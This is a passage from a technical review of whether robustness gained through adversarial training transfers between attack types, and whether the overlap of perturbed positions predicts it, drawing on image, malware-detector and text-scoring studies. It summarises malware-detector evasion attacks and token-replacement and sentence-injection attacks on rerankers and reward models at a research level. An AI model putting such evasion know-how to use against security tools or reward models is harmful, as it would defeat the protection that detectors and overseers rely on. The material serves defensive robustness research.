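Some later work on dense one-step training also examines where the gradient is strongest. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes catastrophic overfitting to gradients concentrated on too few input values. It measures this concentration with a participation ratio, which estimates how many values the gradient is effectively spread over. If a gradient were equally strong at 300 of an image's 3,072 values and zero elsewhere, the ratio would be 300. Its training method uses this ratio to adapt the norm of the one-step attack.

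The method prevented catastrophic overfitting in every configuration tested at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A version with a noisy start and an extra consistency term reached 49.62% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of dense attacks, within 0.5 points of the best one-step methods. This suggests that pixel positions may matter in dense training too, even though a dense attack changes nearly every pixel. But the participation ratio describes a single gradient, so it can't show whether two attacks concentrate on the same pixels.

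## Cases where overlap and transfer come apart

Training on dense attacks often gives little protection against sparse ones, even though a dense mask contains nearly all the positions in any sparse mask. Shared positions are therefore not enough for robustness to transfer. Robustness can also transfer between attacks that change different positions, as some malware detectors trained on changes to one part of a file become harder to fool with changes to another part. These experiments did not measure overlap, so any overlap figure is inferred from how each attack works.

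### Dense training against sparse attacks

Correcting for chance doesn't help much when a mask is dense. Suppose a training attack changes 1,000 of an image's 1,024 pixels, so chance overlap is 97.7%. The corrected rate is 1 if the training mask contains all 20 pixels of a sparse test mask, but falls to −1.13 if it misses one. If the training attack changes all 1,024 pixels, the corrected rate is undefined (0/0).

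In 2018, Modas and colleagues ran SparseFool on two ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with ℓ∞ adversarial training. SparseFool stops once the label changes, so the number of pixels it changes is a rough measure of robustness. It changed a median of 1.27% of pixels (about 13) for the ordinary network and 2.44% (about 25) for the ℓ∞-trained one. They concluded that ℓ∞ training does not significantly improve robustness to sparse perturbations.

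Whether a rise from 13 to 25 pixels looks significant depends on the test's pixel limit. With a limit of 20, SparseFool would succeed on most images against the ordinary network but fail on most against the ℓ∞-trained one. Zhong and Liu used that limit, which helps explain why ℓ∞ training gained 37 points under SparseFool in their tests. The gain would probably have been much smaller with a limit of 5 or 100.

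SparseFool also changes more pixels than necessary. Modas and colleagues compared it with the one-pixel attack, a much slower search that starts with one pixel and allows another each time it fails. On 100 images, that search fooled the ordinary network by changing about two pixels. Some of the rise from 13 to 25 could therefore be because SparseFool searches less well on the ℓ∞-trained network, as the results of Zhong and Liu also suggest.

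The most likely reason for the weak transfer is the size of the changes. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 can change every pixel, but only by about 3% of the brightness range. Training against it therefore covers the pixels a sparse attack changes, but not the size of those changes. Modas and colleagues also limited how far SparseFool could move each pixel when attacking an ordinary ImageNet network. Raising the limit above about 25 on the 0–255 scale barely affected the number of pixels it needed. This suggests that a sparse attack may not need the full range, but even 25 is about three times the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10.

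### Small and large changes to the same pixels

Tramèr and Boneh observed this difference in size in a network trained on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. They tested the network on 1,000 images with ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, some of which follow gradients while others use only the network's decisions.

| Test attack | Ordinary training (%) | ℓ∞ training (%) | Transfer (points) |
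|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, gradient attack (SLIDE) | 13.0 | 66.9 | +53.9 |
| ℓ1, gradient-free attack (Pointwise) | 72.1 | 15.0 | −57.1 |
| ℓ1, worst result for each image | 12.4 | 12.1 | −0.3 |
| ℓ2, gradient attack (PGD) | 11.0 | 78.1 | +67.1 |
| ℓ2, gradient-free attack (Boundary) | 31.0 | 14.0 | −17.0 |
| ℓ2, worst result for each image | 8.5 | 11.3 | +2.8 |

ℓ∞ training seems to protect the network from some ℓ1 attacks and to make it far more vulnerable to others. Taking the worst result across these attacks for each image gives almost no transfer in either direction.

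Tramèr and Boneh traced the pattern to the network's first layer, where training had produced filters that act as thresholds. For a pixel of brightness x, such a filter returns

$$z = \max\big(0,\; a\,(x-0.3)\big),$$

where a is a positive constant. With a = 0.6, raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 leaves z at 0, so an ℓ∞ attack has no effect through this filter. Raising the same pixel to 1 gives z = 0.42. An ℓ1 attack can make that change, but the gradient is zero until the pixel passes 0.3, so a gradient attack gets no signal to try it. A gradient-free attack can find it by trial.

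Most MNIST pixels are black background, and the ℓ∞ training attack could brighten any of them. The network learned to ignore those changes only up to 0.3. Overlap with an ℓ1 attack could therefore be high, although the training gave no real protection against it. The overlap might not be complete, because an attack can't darken a black pixel, so it may leave some unchanged.

### Transfer in one direction

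On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained one network on ℓ∞ perturbations (budget 4/255) and another on ℓ1 perturbations (budget 2000/255, or about 7.8). The table shows robust accuracy under the worst attack of each type.

| Training | ℓ∞ attacks (%) | ℓ1 attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 71.0 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 | 53.4 | 66.2 |

Training on ℓ1 attacks gave 75% of the ℓ∞ robustness that direct ℓ∞ training gave. In the other direction, the figure was only 25%.

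The overlap rate probably ranks these two cases in the wrong order. The ℓ∞ masks cover nearly everything, so they should contain almost all of an ℓ1 mask. At each of its 20 steps, SLIDE, the ℓ1 training attack, changes only the 0.5% to 20% of values with the largest gradients. Its masks should therefore miss part of a typical ℓ∞ mask, yet ℓ1 training transferred much better. The comparison is inexact, because the two budgets may differ in strength and a larger ℓ∞ test budget would have reduced the 53.4%.

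The share of values changed at each step also mattered within ℓ1 training. When Tramèr and Boneh kept it constant, the network overfitted and did not become generally robust. They solved this by drawing a new share at random for each attack.

### Different changes to nearly every pixel

Training on one dense attack can also fail to protect against another. Tramèr and Boneh tested rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. On a photograph, these transformations change nearly every pixel, as ℓ∞ attacks do. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations and shifts classified about 83% of images correctly under that attack but 0.0% under ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ∞-trained network classified only about 9% correctly under rotations and shifts, compared with 5.9% for a network trained without attacks.

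Training on both kinds of attack raised accuracy to 65.7% against an attacker who picks the more harmful one for each image, but accuracy was only 56.0% against an attacker who blends a weaker version of each. Both kinds of attack already change almost every pixel, so blending them adds few new ones. The blended attack succeeds by changing the same pixels in a way that neither training attack did.

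Kang and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2019, using ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. Their 32 attacks consist of five types at six or seven budgets each:

- **ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1** attacks limit the change in pixel values.
- **JPEG** attacks limit the change in the coefficients that JPEG compression uses to describe an image.
- **Elastic** attacks move colours smoothly to nearby locations.

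All of these attacks except ℓ1 typically change most of the image, although an elastic deformation has no effect in a region of uniform colour. Their masks therefore overlap heavily in almost every pairing, so the pairings should give similar results if overlap determined transfer. But transfer from strong elastic training to the other types was negative, as the first section noted.

Training on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks also produces different robustness, even though the two attacks have almost the same masks. Across five budgets, ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than ℓ∞ training against ℓ∞ attacks but higher accuracy against all the other types. The overlap rate can't explain this difference because it is near 1 for both training attacks.

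Kang and colleagues chose budgets ranging from nearly harmless to strong enough to reduce accuracy substantially or confuse people. They drew only conclusions that did not depend on how each attack's strength grew with its budget. The differences are therefore unlikely to come from an unlucky choice of budget. The elastic results are somewhat less certain, because Kang and colleagues were not confident that their elastic attack always came close to the worst deformation.

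### Mutually exclusive perturbations

In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial problem from the first section, two attacks can perturb exactly the same positions and still require opposite defences. They call such types of perturbation mutually exclusive, because a model that resists one is vulnerable to the other.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with mean yη and variance 1. Here η is a constant divided by √d. The ℓ∞ budget is 2η and the ℓ1 budget is 2.

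For example, let d = 10,000, η = 0.02 and p₀ = 0.95. The ℓ∞ attacker can then shift each feature by 0.04. One classifier uses only the sign of x₀, and another uses only the sign of the sum of the weak features.

| Classifier | No attack (%) | ℓ∞ attack (%) | ℓ1 attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 |

The ℓ∞ attack can shift the sum of the weak features by 10,000 × 0.04 = 400, which changes the sum's average from 200 to −200, but it can move x₀ only from 1 to 0.96. The ℓ1 attack can flip x₀ from 1 to −1, but it can shift the sum by at most 2.

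The proof covers every other classifier as well. It uses one ℓ∞ perturbation that makes the weak features look like those of the opposite class, and one ℓ1 perturbation that flips x₀. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when x₀ comes from class +1 and the weak features come from class −1. Let b be the probability that it answers +1 when the sources are swapped. The ℓ∞ perturbation turns an input of class +1 into the first mixture and an input of class −1 into the second, so

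$$\text{accuracy under } \ell_\infty = \tfrac12(1+a-b), \qquad \text{accuracy under } \ell_1 = \tfrac12(1+b-a).$$

The two accuracies always sum to 1. Any gain against one perturbation is an equal loss against the other.

The overlap rate between these two perturbations can rise from 0 to 1 with almost no change in the harm each attack does or in the conflict between them. The rate is 0 here because one perturbation changes only the weak features and the other changes only x₀, which seems to support overlap as a predictor. But a standard ℓ∞ training attack would usually shift x₀ by 0.04 as well, because its budget allows the change. Its mask would then include every feature, so its overlap rate with the ℓ1 perturbation would be 1.

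Robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations conflicts in a similar way with robustness to movements of the image. If the features form a grid and the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N places, the average error rate is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49. A classifier can resist these movements by ignoring the places the strong feature can reach, but it must then rely on weak features that an ℓ∞ attack can reverse.

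### Changes to different parts of a file

In malware detection, training can protect against an attack that changes different positions. In 2023, Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, studied a neural network called MalConv, which reads up to 2 MB of a Windows program as raw bytes and judges whether it is malicious. An attack on such a detector must leave the program working, which limits the bytes it can change. They used three attacks:

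| Attack | Part of the file that changes |
|---|---|
| IPR (in-place replacement) | Existing code |
| Disp (displacement) | Existing code, plus added bytes |
| Kreuk | Added bytes at the end, outside the code |

Disp and Kreuk could enlarge the file by 1%, 3% or 5%. IPR had no such budget because it does not add bytes.

Each adversarial training batch contained four original programs and four altered ones. Lucas and colleagues then attacked each detector with 100 malicious programs that were not in the training data, repeating every attack five times. An attack succeeded if it pushed the detector's score below the threshold at which the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless programs. The table shows attack success rates after 55,000 training batches, averaged over the three budgets for Disp and Kreuk. The rows for Disp and IPR training each show the average across four detectors.

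| Training | Disp attack (%) | IPR attack (%) | Kreuk attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 26 | 84 |
| Disp | 14 | 15 | 65 |
| IPR | 81 | 10 | 83 |
| Kreuk | 66 | 16 | 30 |
| All three | 14 | 13 | 21 |

Kreuk training protected against Disp attacks better than IPR training did, even though Kreuk seems to share fewer modified positions with Disp. Lucas and colleagues note that Kreuk and Disp modify different parts of the program, while IPR and Disp both change existing code. Kreuk training reduced the success of Disp attacks by 24 points, and IPR training reduced it by only 9. Disp training reduced the success of Kreuk attacks by 19 points.

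IPR and Kreuk provide a cleaner comparison because IPR changes only existing code and Kreuk only adds bytes after it. Their overlap should be zero whichever denominator is used, which predicts no transfer in either direction. IPR training did have almost no effect on Kreuk attacks, which still succeeded 83% of the time instead of 84%. But Kreuk training cut IPR success from 26% to 16%.

Lucas and colleagues do not report byte overlap in the main text or the appendices. The overlap between Disp and the other attacks is particularly uncertain because Disp both alters code and adds bytes. The test set is also small, with only 100 programs, so a fall of 10 points corresponds to about ten programs.

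There is some evidence of transfer beyond these three attacks. Lucas and colleagues tested the detector trained on all three against a separate collection of changes to section names, added sections and the file's checksum. It detected 49% of the altered programs, compared with 23% for the original detector. Some of these changes occasionally broke the programs, so not every program that evaded detection would have worked.

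### Blocks of misleading bytes

Lucas and colleagues suggest that the detector learns to discount blocks of bytes optimised to mislead it. Disp and Kreuk both produce such blocks, though in different parts of the file. IPR makes more constrained edits to existing instructions, so training on it may teach the detector little about these blocks.

A control experiment supports this account. Lucas and colleagues trained one detector on files with random bytes added at the end, instead of bytes optimised by the Kreuk attack. Kreuk attacks still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 30% after training on optimised bytes. Both training methods added bytes in the same place, up to the same 1% budget, so position can't explain the difference. Disp gave a similar result, with success falling to 78% after random training and 13% after optimised training.

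Optimising the Disp training examples further also improved transfer to Kreuk. Kreuk attacks succeeded 79% of the time when the training attack made one pass through each program, and 55% of the time when it made ten. Lucas and colleagues conclude that moving code does little to protect against Kreuk until the added bytes become more misleading. But extra passes may also change more positions, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with random bytes.

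MalConv's structure suggests why a block's location might matter so little. Like many image networks, it uses convolution and max-pooling, but its pooling layer keeps only each filter's largest response over the whole file. Suppose one filter responds to patterns common in harmless programs, and its largest response to a malicious program is 0.3. If an attack adds a block with a response of 0.9, the pooled value becomes 0.9 whether the block is in the middle or at the end. Training that makes the detector rely less on this filter would help against either placement.

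Lucas and colleagues did not test this mechanism, and the fixed-patch results on traffic signs show that shared filters don't guarantee transfer. The mechanism also doesn't explain the effect of Kreuk training on IPR, because IPR adds no blocks.

Training on IPR may also transfer poorly because IPR is a weaker attack. It fooled the original detector only 26% of the time, compared with 90% for Disp. Lucas and colleagues suspect that Disp's greater success causes larger weight updates, especially early in training. Training on a version of Disp weakened to match IPR's success rate would show how much of the difference in transfer comes from attack strength.

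### Small blocks and larger ones

Training on small added blocks also protects against larger ones. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists the earlier Kreuk results separately for each test budget. The 2023 work used for comparison a Kreuk-trained detector whose training included only blocks of up to 1% of the file size.

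The overlap rate in the table below is calculated by assuming that every block starts right after the original file and counting each added byte as one position.

| Test block (% of file) | Overlap rate | Success, ordinary training (%) | Success, Kreuk training (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 65 | 19 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 90 | 37 | 53 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 95 | 50 | 45 |

The overlap rate falls by a factor of five, but protection in percentage points hardly changes. As a share of the original success rate, protection drops from 71% to 47%, still much less than the drop in overlap. If the end of the file counts as a single insertion point, the overlap rate is 1 in every row, so it does not explain the decline in protection either.

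Covering more positions in training gave worse results. When Lucas and colleagues trained on Kreuk blocks of all three sizes, all three attacks succeeded 94% of the time. At the threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless programs, the detector caught only 17% of unaltered malware, down from 96%, so most malicious programs evaded detection even before an attack.

### Greedy and GreedyBlock training

The 2023 work also includes Greedy training, which drops the requirement that altered programs still run. It changes up to 1% of a file's bytes to misleading values and trains the detector on the result. It chooses the bytes using integrated gradients, which estimate how much each byte contributes to the detector's answer compared with an empty file. Positions beyond the end of the program match the empty file and therefore score zero. Greedy should therefore change only existing bytes and not overlap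 with Kreuk, which changes only added ones.

Despite this, Greedy training reduced the success rate of Kreuk attacks from 84% to 54%, Disp attacks from 90% to 67%, and IPR attacks from 26% to 22%. But it also lowered malware detection from 96% to 86%, again at the threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless programs.

In the 2024 work, Lucas and colleagues introduce GreedyBlock training, which groups the altered bytes into one to five contiguous blocks. They expected this to imitate Disp and Kreuk more closely and to make the detector evaluate larger portions of a file. They define robustness as 1 minus the success rate of the most successful attack, counting each Disp and Kreuk budget as a separate attack. The table compares the most robust detector from each kind of training.

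| Training | Robustness | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| IPR | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Disp | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| Kreuk | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| All three attacks | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Greedy | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| GreedyBlock | 0.83 | 0.96 |

The best GreedyBlock detector was more robust than the one trained directly on all three test attacks. It also resisted Kreuk attacks better than the Kreuk-trained detector. With added blocks of 5%, for example, Kreuk attacks succeeded 17% of the time against the GreedyBlock detector and 50% against the Kreuk-trained one. GreedyBlock selects its blocks by integrated gradients, so they probably share few positions with bytes added at the end of a file.

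Grouping the bytes was not the only change from Greedy training, however. Lucas and colleagues also made these changes:

- **Dropout.** They randomly set some inputs and internal values to zero during training, which discourages reliance on a few bytes.
- **Batches.** They altered one program per batch instead of half of them.
- **Budget.** They tried altering as little as 0.25% of each file.
- **Training time.** They trained for up to three epochs instead of one.

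Dropout alone could make a detector spread its reliance over more bytes, much as equal weights protected the linear classifier. The search over settings also favours GreedyBlock. Lucas and colleagues trained 375 detectors and reported the most robust, which they chose using the same 100 programs they used for the final figures. Its lead over training on all three attacks is about 16 of those programs, and some of it may be luck.

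The two papers also differ on how Greedy chooses its positions. The 2023 paper describes selection by importance, but the 2024 paper says the misleading bytes were placed randomly. If the 2024 description is right, GreedyBlock changed both the choice of bytes and their grouping.

The 375 detectors include 75 with a GreedyBlock budget of zero, which were trained with dropout but no altered programs. Comparing them with the other 300 would show how much the altered programs add. To isolate the effect of grouping, an experimenter would need to train some detectors on programs with scattered bytes altered and others on programs with blocks altered, using the same dropout, budget, batches and number of epochs. Recording which bytes each method changed would also show whether the better detector was trained on changes to more of the positions that the test attacks use.

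## Other predictors of transfer, and how a predictor is tested

Overlap compares two attacks by the positions they change. Other measures compare attacks by their effect on a model's internal features, its outputs or its accuracy. For some of these, unlike overlap, a small value provably limits how much more damage one attack can do than another. That limit can still be too loose to predict anything, so each measure also needs testing on models and attacks that weren't used to design it.

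### Variation of extracted features

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when robustness to a training attack extends to a stronger test attack. They describe an attack by the set N(x) of altered inputs that it allows, and assume that the test attack allows everything the training attack does and more. The network first computes a list of features, h(x), and a final classifier turns these into an answer. The variation of the features under an attack is

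$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big],$$

which is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an input, averaged over inputs. If A is the training attack and B the test attack, then

$$L_B-L_A\le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,B).$$

L_A and L_B are the model's average worst-case losses under the two attacks. The constant ρ limits how quickly the loss changes with the output, and σ limits how quickly the output changes with the features. If the test attack can barely change the features, it can't raise the loss much more than the training attack does.

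Calculating V(h, B) requires searching over every perturbation the test attack allows, which is itself a kind of attack. Dai and colleagues therefore look for an expansion function s that bounds the test variation from the training variation alone. It must satisfy s(0) = 0 and V(h, B) ≤ s(V(h, A)) for every feature extractor h under consideration.

The six-feature classifier from the linear-model section can illustrate a case where no such function exists. If its score is its only feature and the training attack can flip only features 1 and 2, weights of (0, 0, 3, 2, 1, 1) reduce the training variation to zero. A test attack that can flip any two features still changes the score by up to 2(3 + 2) = 10. No expansion function can exist for this pair of attacks, because s(0) would have to be at least 10.

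If the training attack can instead flip any single feature, then flipping two changes the score by at most twice as much, and s(x) = 2x works. In this example, the guarantee requires that the training attack can reach every position the test attack can. The two attacks can still choose different positions on a given image, so the overlap rate could be low.

For neural networks, Dai and colleagues estimated expansion functions from 315 saved CIFAR-10 networks for each training norm. They fitted the lowest line through the origin that lay on or above every measured pair of variations. Its slope was 1.00 from ℓ∞ training to a test set that also allowed ℓ2 perturbations, and 16.12 from ℓ2 training to one that also allowed ℓ∞ perturbations. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks are both dense, so the overlap rate would be close to 1 in both directions. They caution that their bounds can be loose and may be poor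 predictors of the loss under an unforeseen attack.

### Distance between logits

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, removed the assumption that one attack allows everything the other does. They measure how far each attack can move the logits, which are the network's raw scores for each class. For attack j, the largest movement on input x is

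$$d_j(x)=\max_{x'\in C_j(x)}\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2,$$

where C_j(x) is the set of altered inputs that the attack allows and h now gives the logits. If attack 1 causes the larger loss, then with high probability

$$L_1-L_2\le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i)+d_2(x_i)\big)+D.$$

M₁ bounds how quickly the loss changes with the logits, and D accounts for sampling error and shrinks as the number of inputs n grows.

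The right-hand side adds the two distances, so it doesn't measure how similar the attacks are. Two identical attacks have zero gap in loss, but the sum can still be large. A small sum does guarantee a small gap, because neither attack moves the logits far. The theorem applies to losses that change gradually with the logits, so it doesn't directly cover robust accuracy, which jumps when the predicted label changes.

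The theorem suggests adding a penalty to the training loss for large changes in the logits under the training attack. The 2025 work compares this penalty with one based on variation and two based on random noise. The table shows the percentage accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks trained on ℓ2 attacks. The StAdv attack shifts parts of the image slightly. The average covers 12 attacks, including ℓ2.

| Penalty | Unaltered | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | StAdv | Average |
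|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 70.0 | 29.4 | 0.8 | 44.3 |
| Variation | 90.0 | 70.4 | 34.6 | 13.4 | 48.9 |
| Logit distance | 89.6 | 70.3 | 34.2 | 17.4 | 48.9 |
| Uniform noise | 88.3 | 66.7 | 27.4 | 26.2 | 49.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 86.9 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 | 49.3 |

All five networks trained on the same dense attack, so their overlap with StAdv should be almost identical, but their accuracy under StAdv ranges from 0.8% to 26.2%. In a separate run with a stronger logit penalty, accuracy under StAdv rose from 2.1% to 48.2%, while accuracy under ℓ2 attacks stayed at about 70%.

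The noise penalties discourage movement of the logits under random changes, without using the training attack. They raised the average about as much as the logit penalty did, which suggests that general stability of the outputs matters more than stability under one particular attack. All of these results come from changing how the network trains, whereas a predictor has to rank attack pairs for networks that already exist.

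Dai and colleagues also trained a network on ℓ∞ attacks without a penalty, which allows a rough check of the expansion slopes. Its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks was 59.4%, compared with 70.0% for the ℓ2-trained network. The ℓ2-trained network's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks was 29.4%, compared with 51.0% for the ℓ∞-trained network. Robustness transferred better from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, the direction with the smaller slope. The check covers only one pair of norms, and the slopes came from a different network architecture.

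### Similarity between text attacks

Attacks can also be compared by the examples they produce. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* for a task in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. They used an existing dataset in which people had written hypotheses to fool a series of models over three rounds. They trained a language model, BERT-Large, on round 1 and on synthetic attacks derived from that round, then tested it on rounds 2 and 3.

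They compared several ways to generate the synthetic attacks. TextFooler replaces the words that most affect the model's prediction. Direct imitation (DI) trains a text generator on the human attacks, and ICE also steers the generator towards the intended label. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Added training data | Round 2 accuracy | Round 3 accuracy | Correct labels | Attack success |
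|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 29.4 | – | – |
| TextFooler | 27.9 | 30.3 | 51 | 98 |
| DI | 39.1 | 40.2 | 39 | 87 |
| ICE | 43.4 | 39.9 | 78 | 88 |

Sinha and colleagues measured similarity with MAUVE, which scores how closely two collections of text resemble each other on a scale from 0 to 1. TextFooler's examples were more similar to round 2 than DI's, but adding TextFooler's examples to training lowered accuracy on round 2 by 4.6 points, while adding DI's raised it by 6.6. Label correctness and attack success rate, two other common measures of attack quality, predicted these effects no better. DI's examples had the fewest correct labels, and TextFooler's had the highest success rate against the model trained on round 1.

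TextFooler may score well on similarity because it leaves much of the human text unchanged. The model has already trained on that text, so the resemblance to round 2 adds little new information. Position overlap could be misleading in the same way if two attacks overlap only because both concentrate on the main object in an image.

The comparison covers only three generators, too few to estimate how often similarity fails to predict transfer. The test attacks were also fixed in advance, and people had written them to fool other models. An adaptive attacker might have found different weaknesses in each newly trained model.

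### The corruption overlapping score

*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) uses "overlap" in a different sense. It studies corruptions, which are ordinary kinds of image damage such as blur, noise and fog. Two corruptions overlap if training on one makes a network more robust to the other.

They define robustness to a corruption as accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Let G(a → b) be the gain in robustness to corruption b from training on corruption a, compared with ordinary training. Their score is then

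$$O_{a,b}=\max\left\{0,\;\frac12\left(\frac{G(a\to b)}{G(b\to b)}+\frac{G(b\to a)}{G(a\to a)}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction is the gain from training on the other corruption divided by the gain from training on the tested one. This is essentially robustness transfer on a different scale, so a high score can't explain why robustness transfers.

Averaging also removes any difference between the two directions. For example, Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks were 75% in one direction and 25% in the other. They would give a score of 0.50, the same as a pair of corruptions with 50% in each direction.

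The score can still be used to predict results for networks that weren't used to calculate it. Laugros and colleagues computed it for the 15 corruptions in the ImageNet-C benchmark with two network architectures and got very similar results. They also found two new corruptions that scored zero with all 15. One replaces the border of the image with a single brightness value, and the other does the same to a randomly placed square.

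They then tested four published networks that resist the ImageNet-C corruptions better than an ordinary network. Three did worse than the ordinary network on both new corruptions, and the fourth did slightly better on one and equally well on the other. These results matched the prediction, based on the zero scores, that robustness to ImageNet-C wouldn't carry over.

Position overlap would have predicted the opposite. The border covers 17% to 64% of a 224 × 224 image, and the square covers 5% to 29%. Gaussian noise, one of the ImageNet-C corruptions, changes nearly every pixel, so its overlap rate with the border or the square is close to 1.

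### Transfer between attacks on text scoring models

More recent evidence comes from *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026), which studied three kinds of models that score text. Retrievers find passages relevant to a query, rerankers order those passages, and reward models score a chatbot's answers during its training.

Two of their attacks differ clearly in the positions they change. HotFlip uses gradients to replace existing tokens (words or parts of words) until an irrelevant or inferior text gets the top score. Sentence injection inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score goes up. The table shows the average number of edits HotFlip needed, counting failures as 512, and the success rate of sentence injection.

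| Model | Training attack | HotFlip edits needed | Injection success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | None | 16.2 | 31.2 |
| Retriever | HotFlip | 18.4 | 30.2 |
| Retriever | Injection | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Reranker | None | 61.8 | 21.1 |
| Reranker | HotFlip | 178 | 21.8 |
| Reranker | Injection | 52.4 | 0.2 |
| Reward model | None | 93.8 | 2.3 |
| Reward model | HotFlip | 258 | 2.0 |
| Reward model | Injection | 142 | 0.03 |

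If each inserted word counts as a new position, HotFlip and sentence injection share no positions, so overlap predicts no transfer between them. That prediction is roughly right for the retriever. But injection training made HotFlip slightly easier on the reranker, and on the reward model it increased the number of edits HotFlip needed by about half. Because the two attacks work in the same way on all three models, a predictor based only on the attacks' positions can't account for these differences.

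Tamber and colleagues also trained models with PGD, which slightly changes the numerical representation of every token. The success rate of injection attacks against the reranker fell only from 21.1% to 20.1%. Changing the representations of existing tokens in training therefore gave little protection against new tokens.

HotFlip succeeded 100% of the time against every retriever in the comparison, so its success rate couldn't distinguish between them. The number of edits it needed ranged from 16.0 to 24.2 across the training methods, which makes it a useful outcome for testing predictors.

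### What overlap costs to compute

Computing overlap requires the test attack's masks, which normally come from running the test attack. If that attack has already run on the trained model, its success rate is known, so predicting it from overlap saves no work. Overlap may still help explain the result.

Taking the masks from an ordinary reference model instead could save work. With 12 attacks, running each one once on the reference model would give overlap rates for all 132 ordered pairs of different attacks. Measuring transfer directly would require adversarially training 12 networks and testing each against the other 11 attacks. The shortcut depends on the reference model's masks resembling those from the trained networks. In the six-feature example they didn't, because training changed which features the best test attack perturbed. Comparing the two sets of masks for a few trained networks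 would show how serious this mismatch is.

A small sample of images offers less of an advantage. Running the test attack on 100 images gives an estimate of robust accuracy as well as the masks. If accuracy is near 50%, the standard error of that estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}}=0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points. Overlap on the same images would be useful only if it improved on this direct estimate. It might do so if it varied little between images and tracked robustness closely, but no published experiment has tested this.

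Sometimes an attack's rules determine which positions it changes, so there is no need to run the attack to find them. An attack that can only append bytes to a file must change the end of the file, and a patch with a fixed location has a known mask. Measuring overlap then takes almost no computation, though the malware results show that such coarse comparisons can mislead.

The masks could also come from an attack that needs less compute than the test attack, such as 20-step sPGD instead of Sparse-AutoAttack. But that attack would also produce a success rate, which may predict transfer better than mask overlap does.

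### Robustness proxies for malware detectors

Malware research has a strong reason to use cheap predictors. Lucas and colleagues found in their 2024 work that creating one altered program took 908 seconds on average with IPR and 487 seconds with Disp, but only about 5 seconds with Kreuk. They therefore tried to predict a detector's robustness from measurements that are quick to make, which they call robustness proxies. There are three kinds:

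- **Gradients and attributions.** These include the size and smoothness of the scores that estimate each byte's influence on the detector.
- **Kreuk attacks.** The proxies include the success rate at each budget and the average over all three.
- **Ordinary performance.** This covers the share of unaltered malware detected and the threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless programs.

An algorithm selected the most useful proxies one at a time, and a linear regression combined them into a prediction. Lucas and colleagues fitted the regression on 81 of their 375 GreedyBlock detectors and tested it on the other 294. The correlation between predicted and measured robustness was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. It was 0.96 for IPR success and 0.86 for Disp success. Attacking the 294 detectors in order of predicted robustness would have found the best one after about 4% of them.

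The figure of 0.92 needs some care because the success of the Kreuk attack can affect both the proxies and the robustness measure. Robustness depends on the strongest attack, which was Kreuk for the best detector, so that detector's robustness follows directly from one of the proxies. The correlations for IPR and Disp are a fairer test because no proxy was based on either attack.

In a second experiment, Lucas and colleagues excluded detectors that caught less than 80% of unaltered malware, leaving 246, then fitted a new regression on 49 of them and tested it on the other 197. The correlation fell to 0.81 for IPR and 0.79 for Disp, but stayed at 0.91 for robustness. The earlier regression probably predicted IPR well partly because it separated working detectors from broken ones.

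The choice of test detectors also affects how strict the test is. The 375 detectors appear to come from 125 training runs, each saved after one, two and three epochs. The first experiment held out whole runs for testing. The second selected test detectors at random, so it could fit the regression on a detector after two epochs and test it on the same detector after three, which makes prediction easier because the two versions are similar.

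Lucas and colleagues repeated the second procedure on 101 detectors with a different architecture and obtained a correlation of 0.83. They fitted a new regression, so the result supports the general method but doesn't show that one fitted formula works for both architectures. In each experiment, the predictor was fitted and tested on the same attacks, which is easier than predicting transfer to unfamiliar ones.

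### Why the correlation fell among the best detectors

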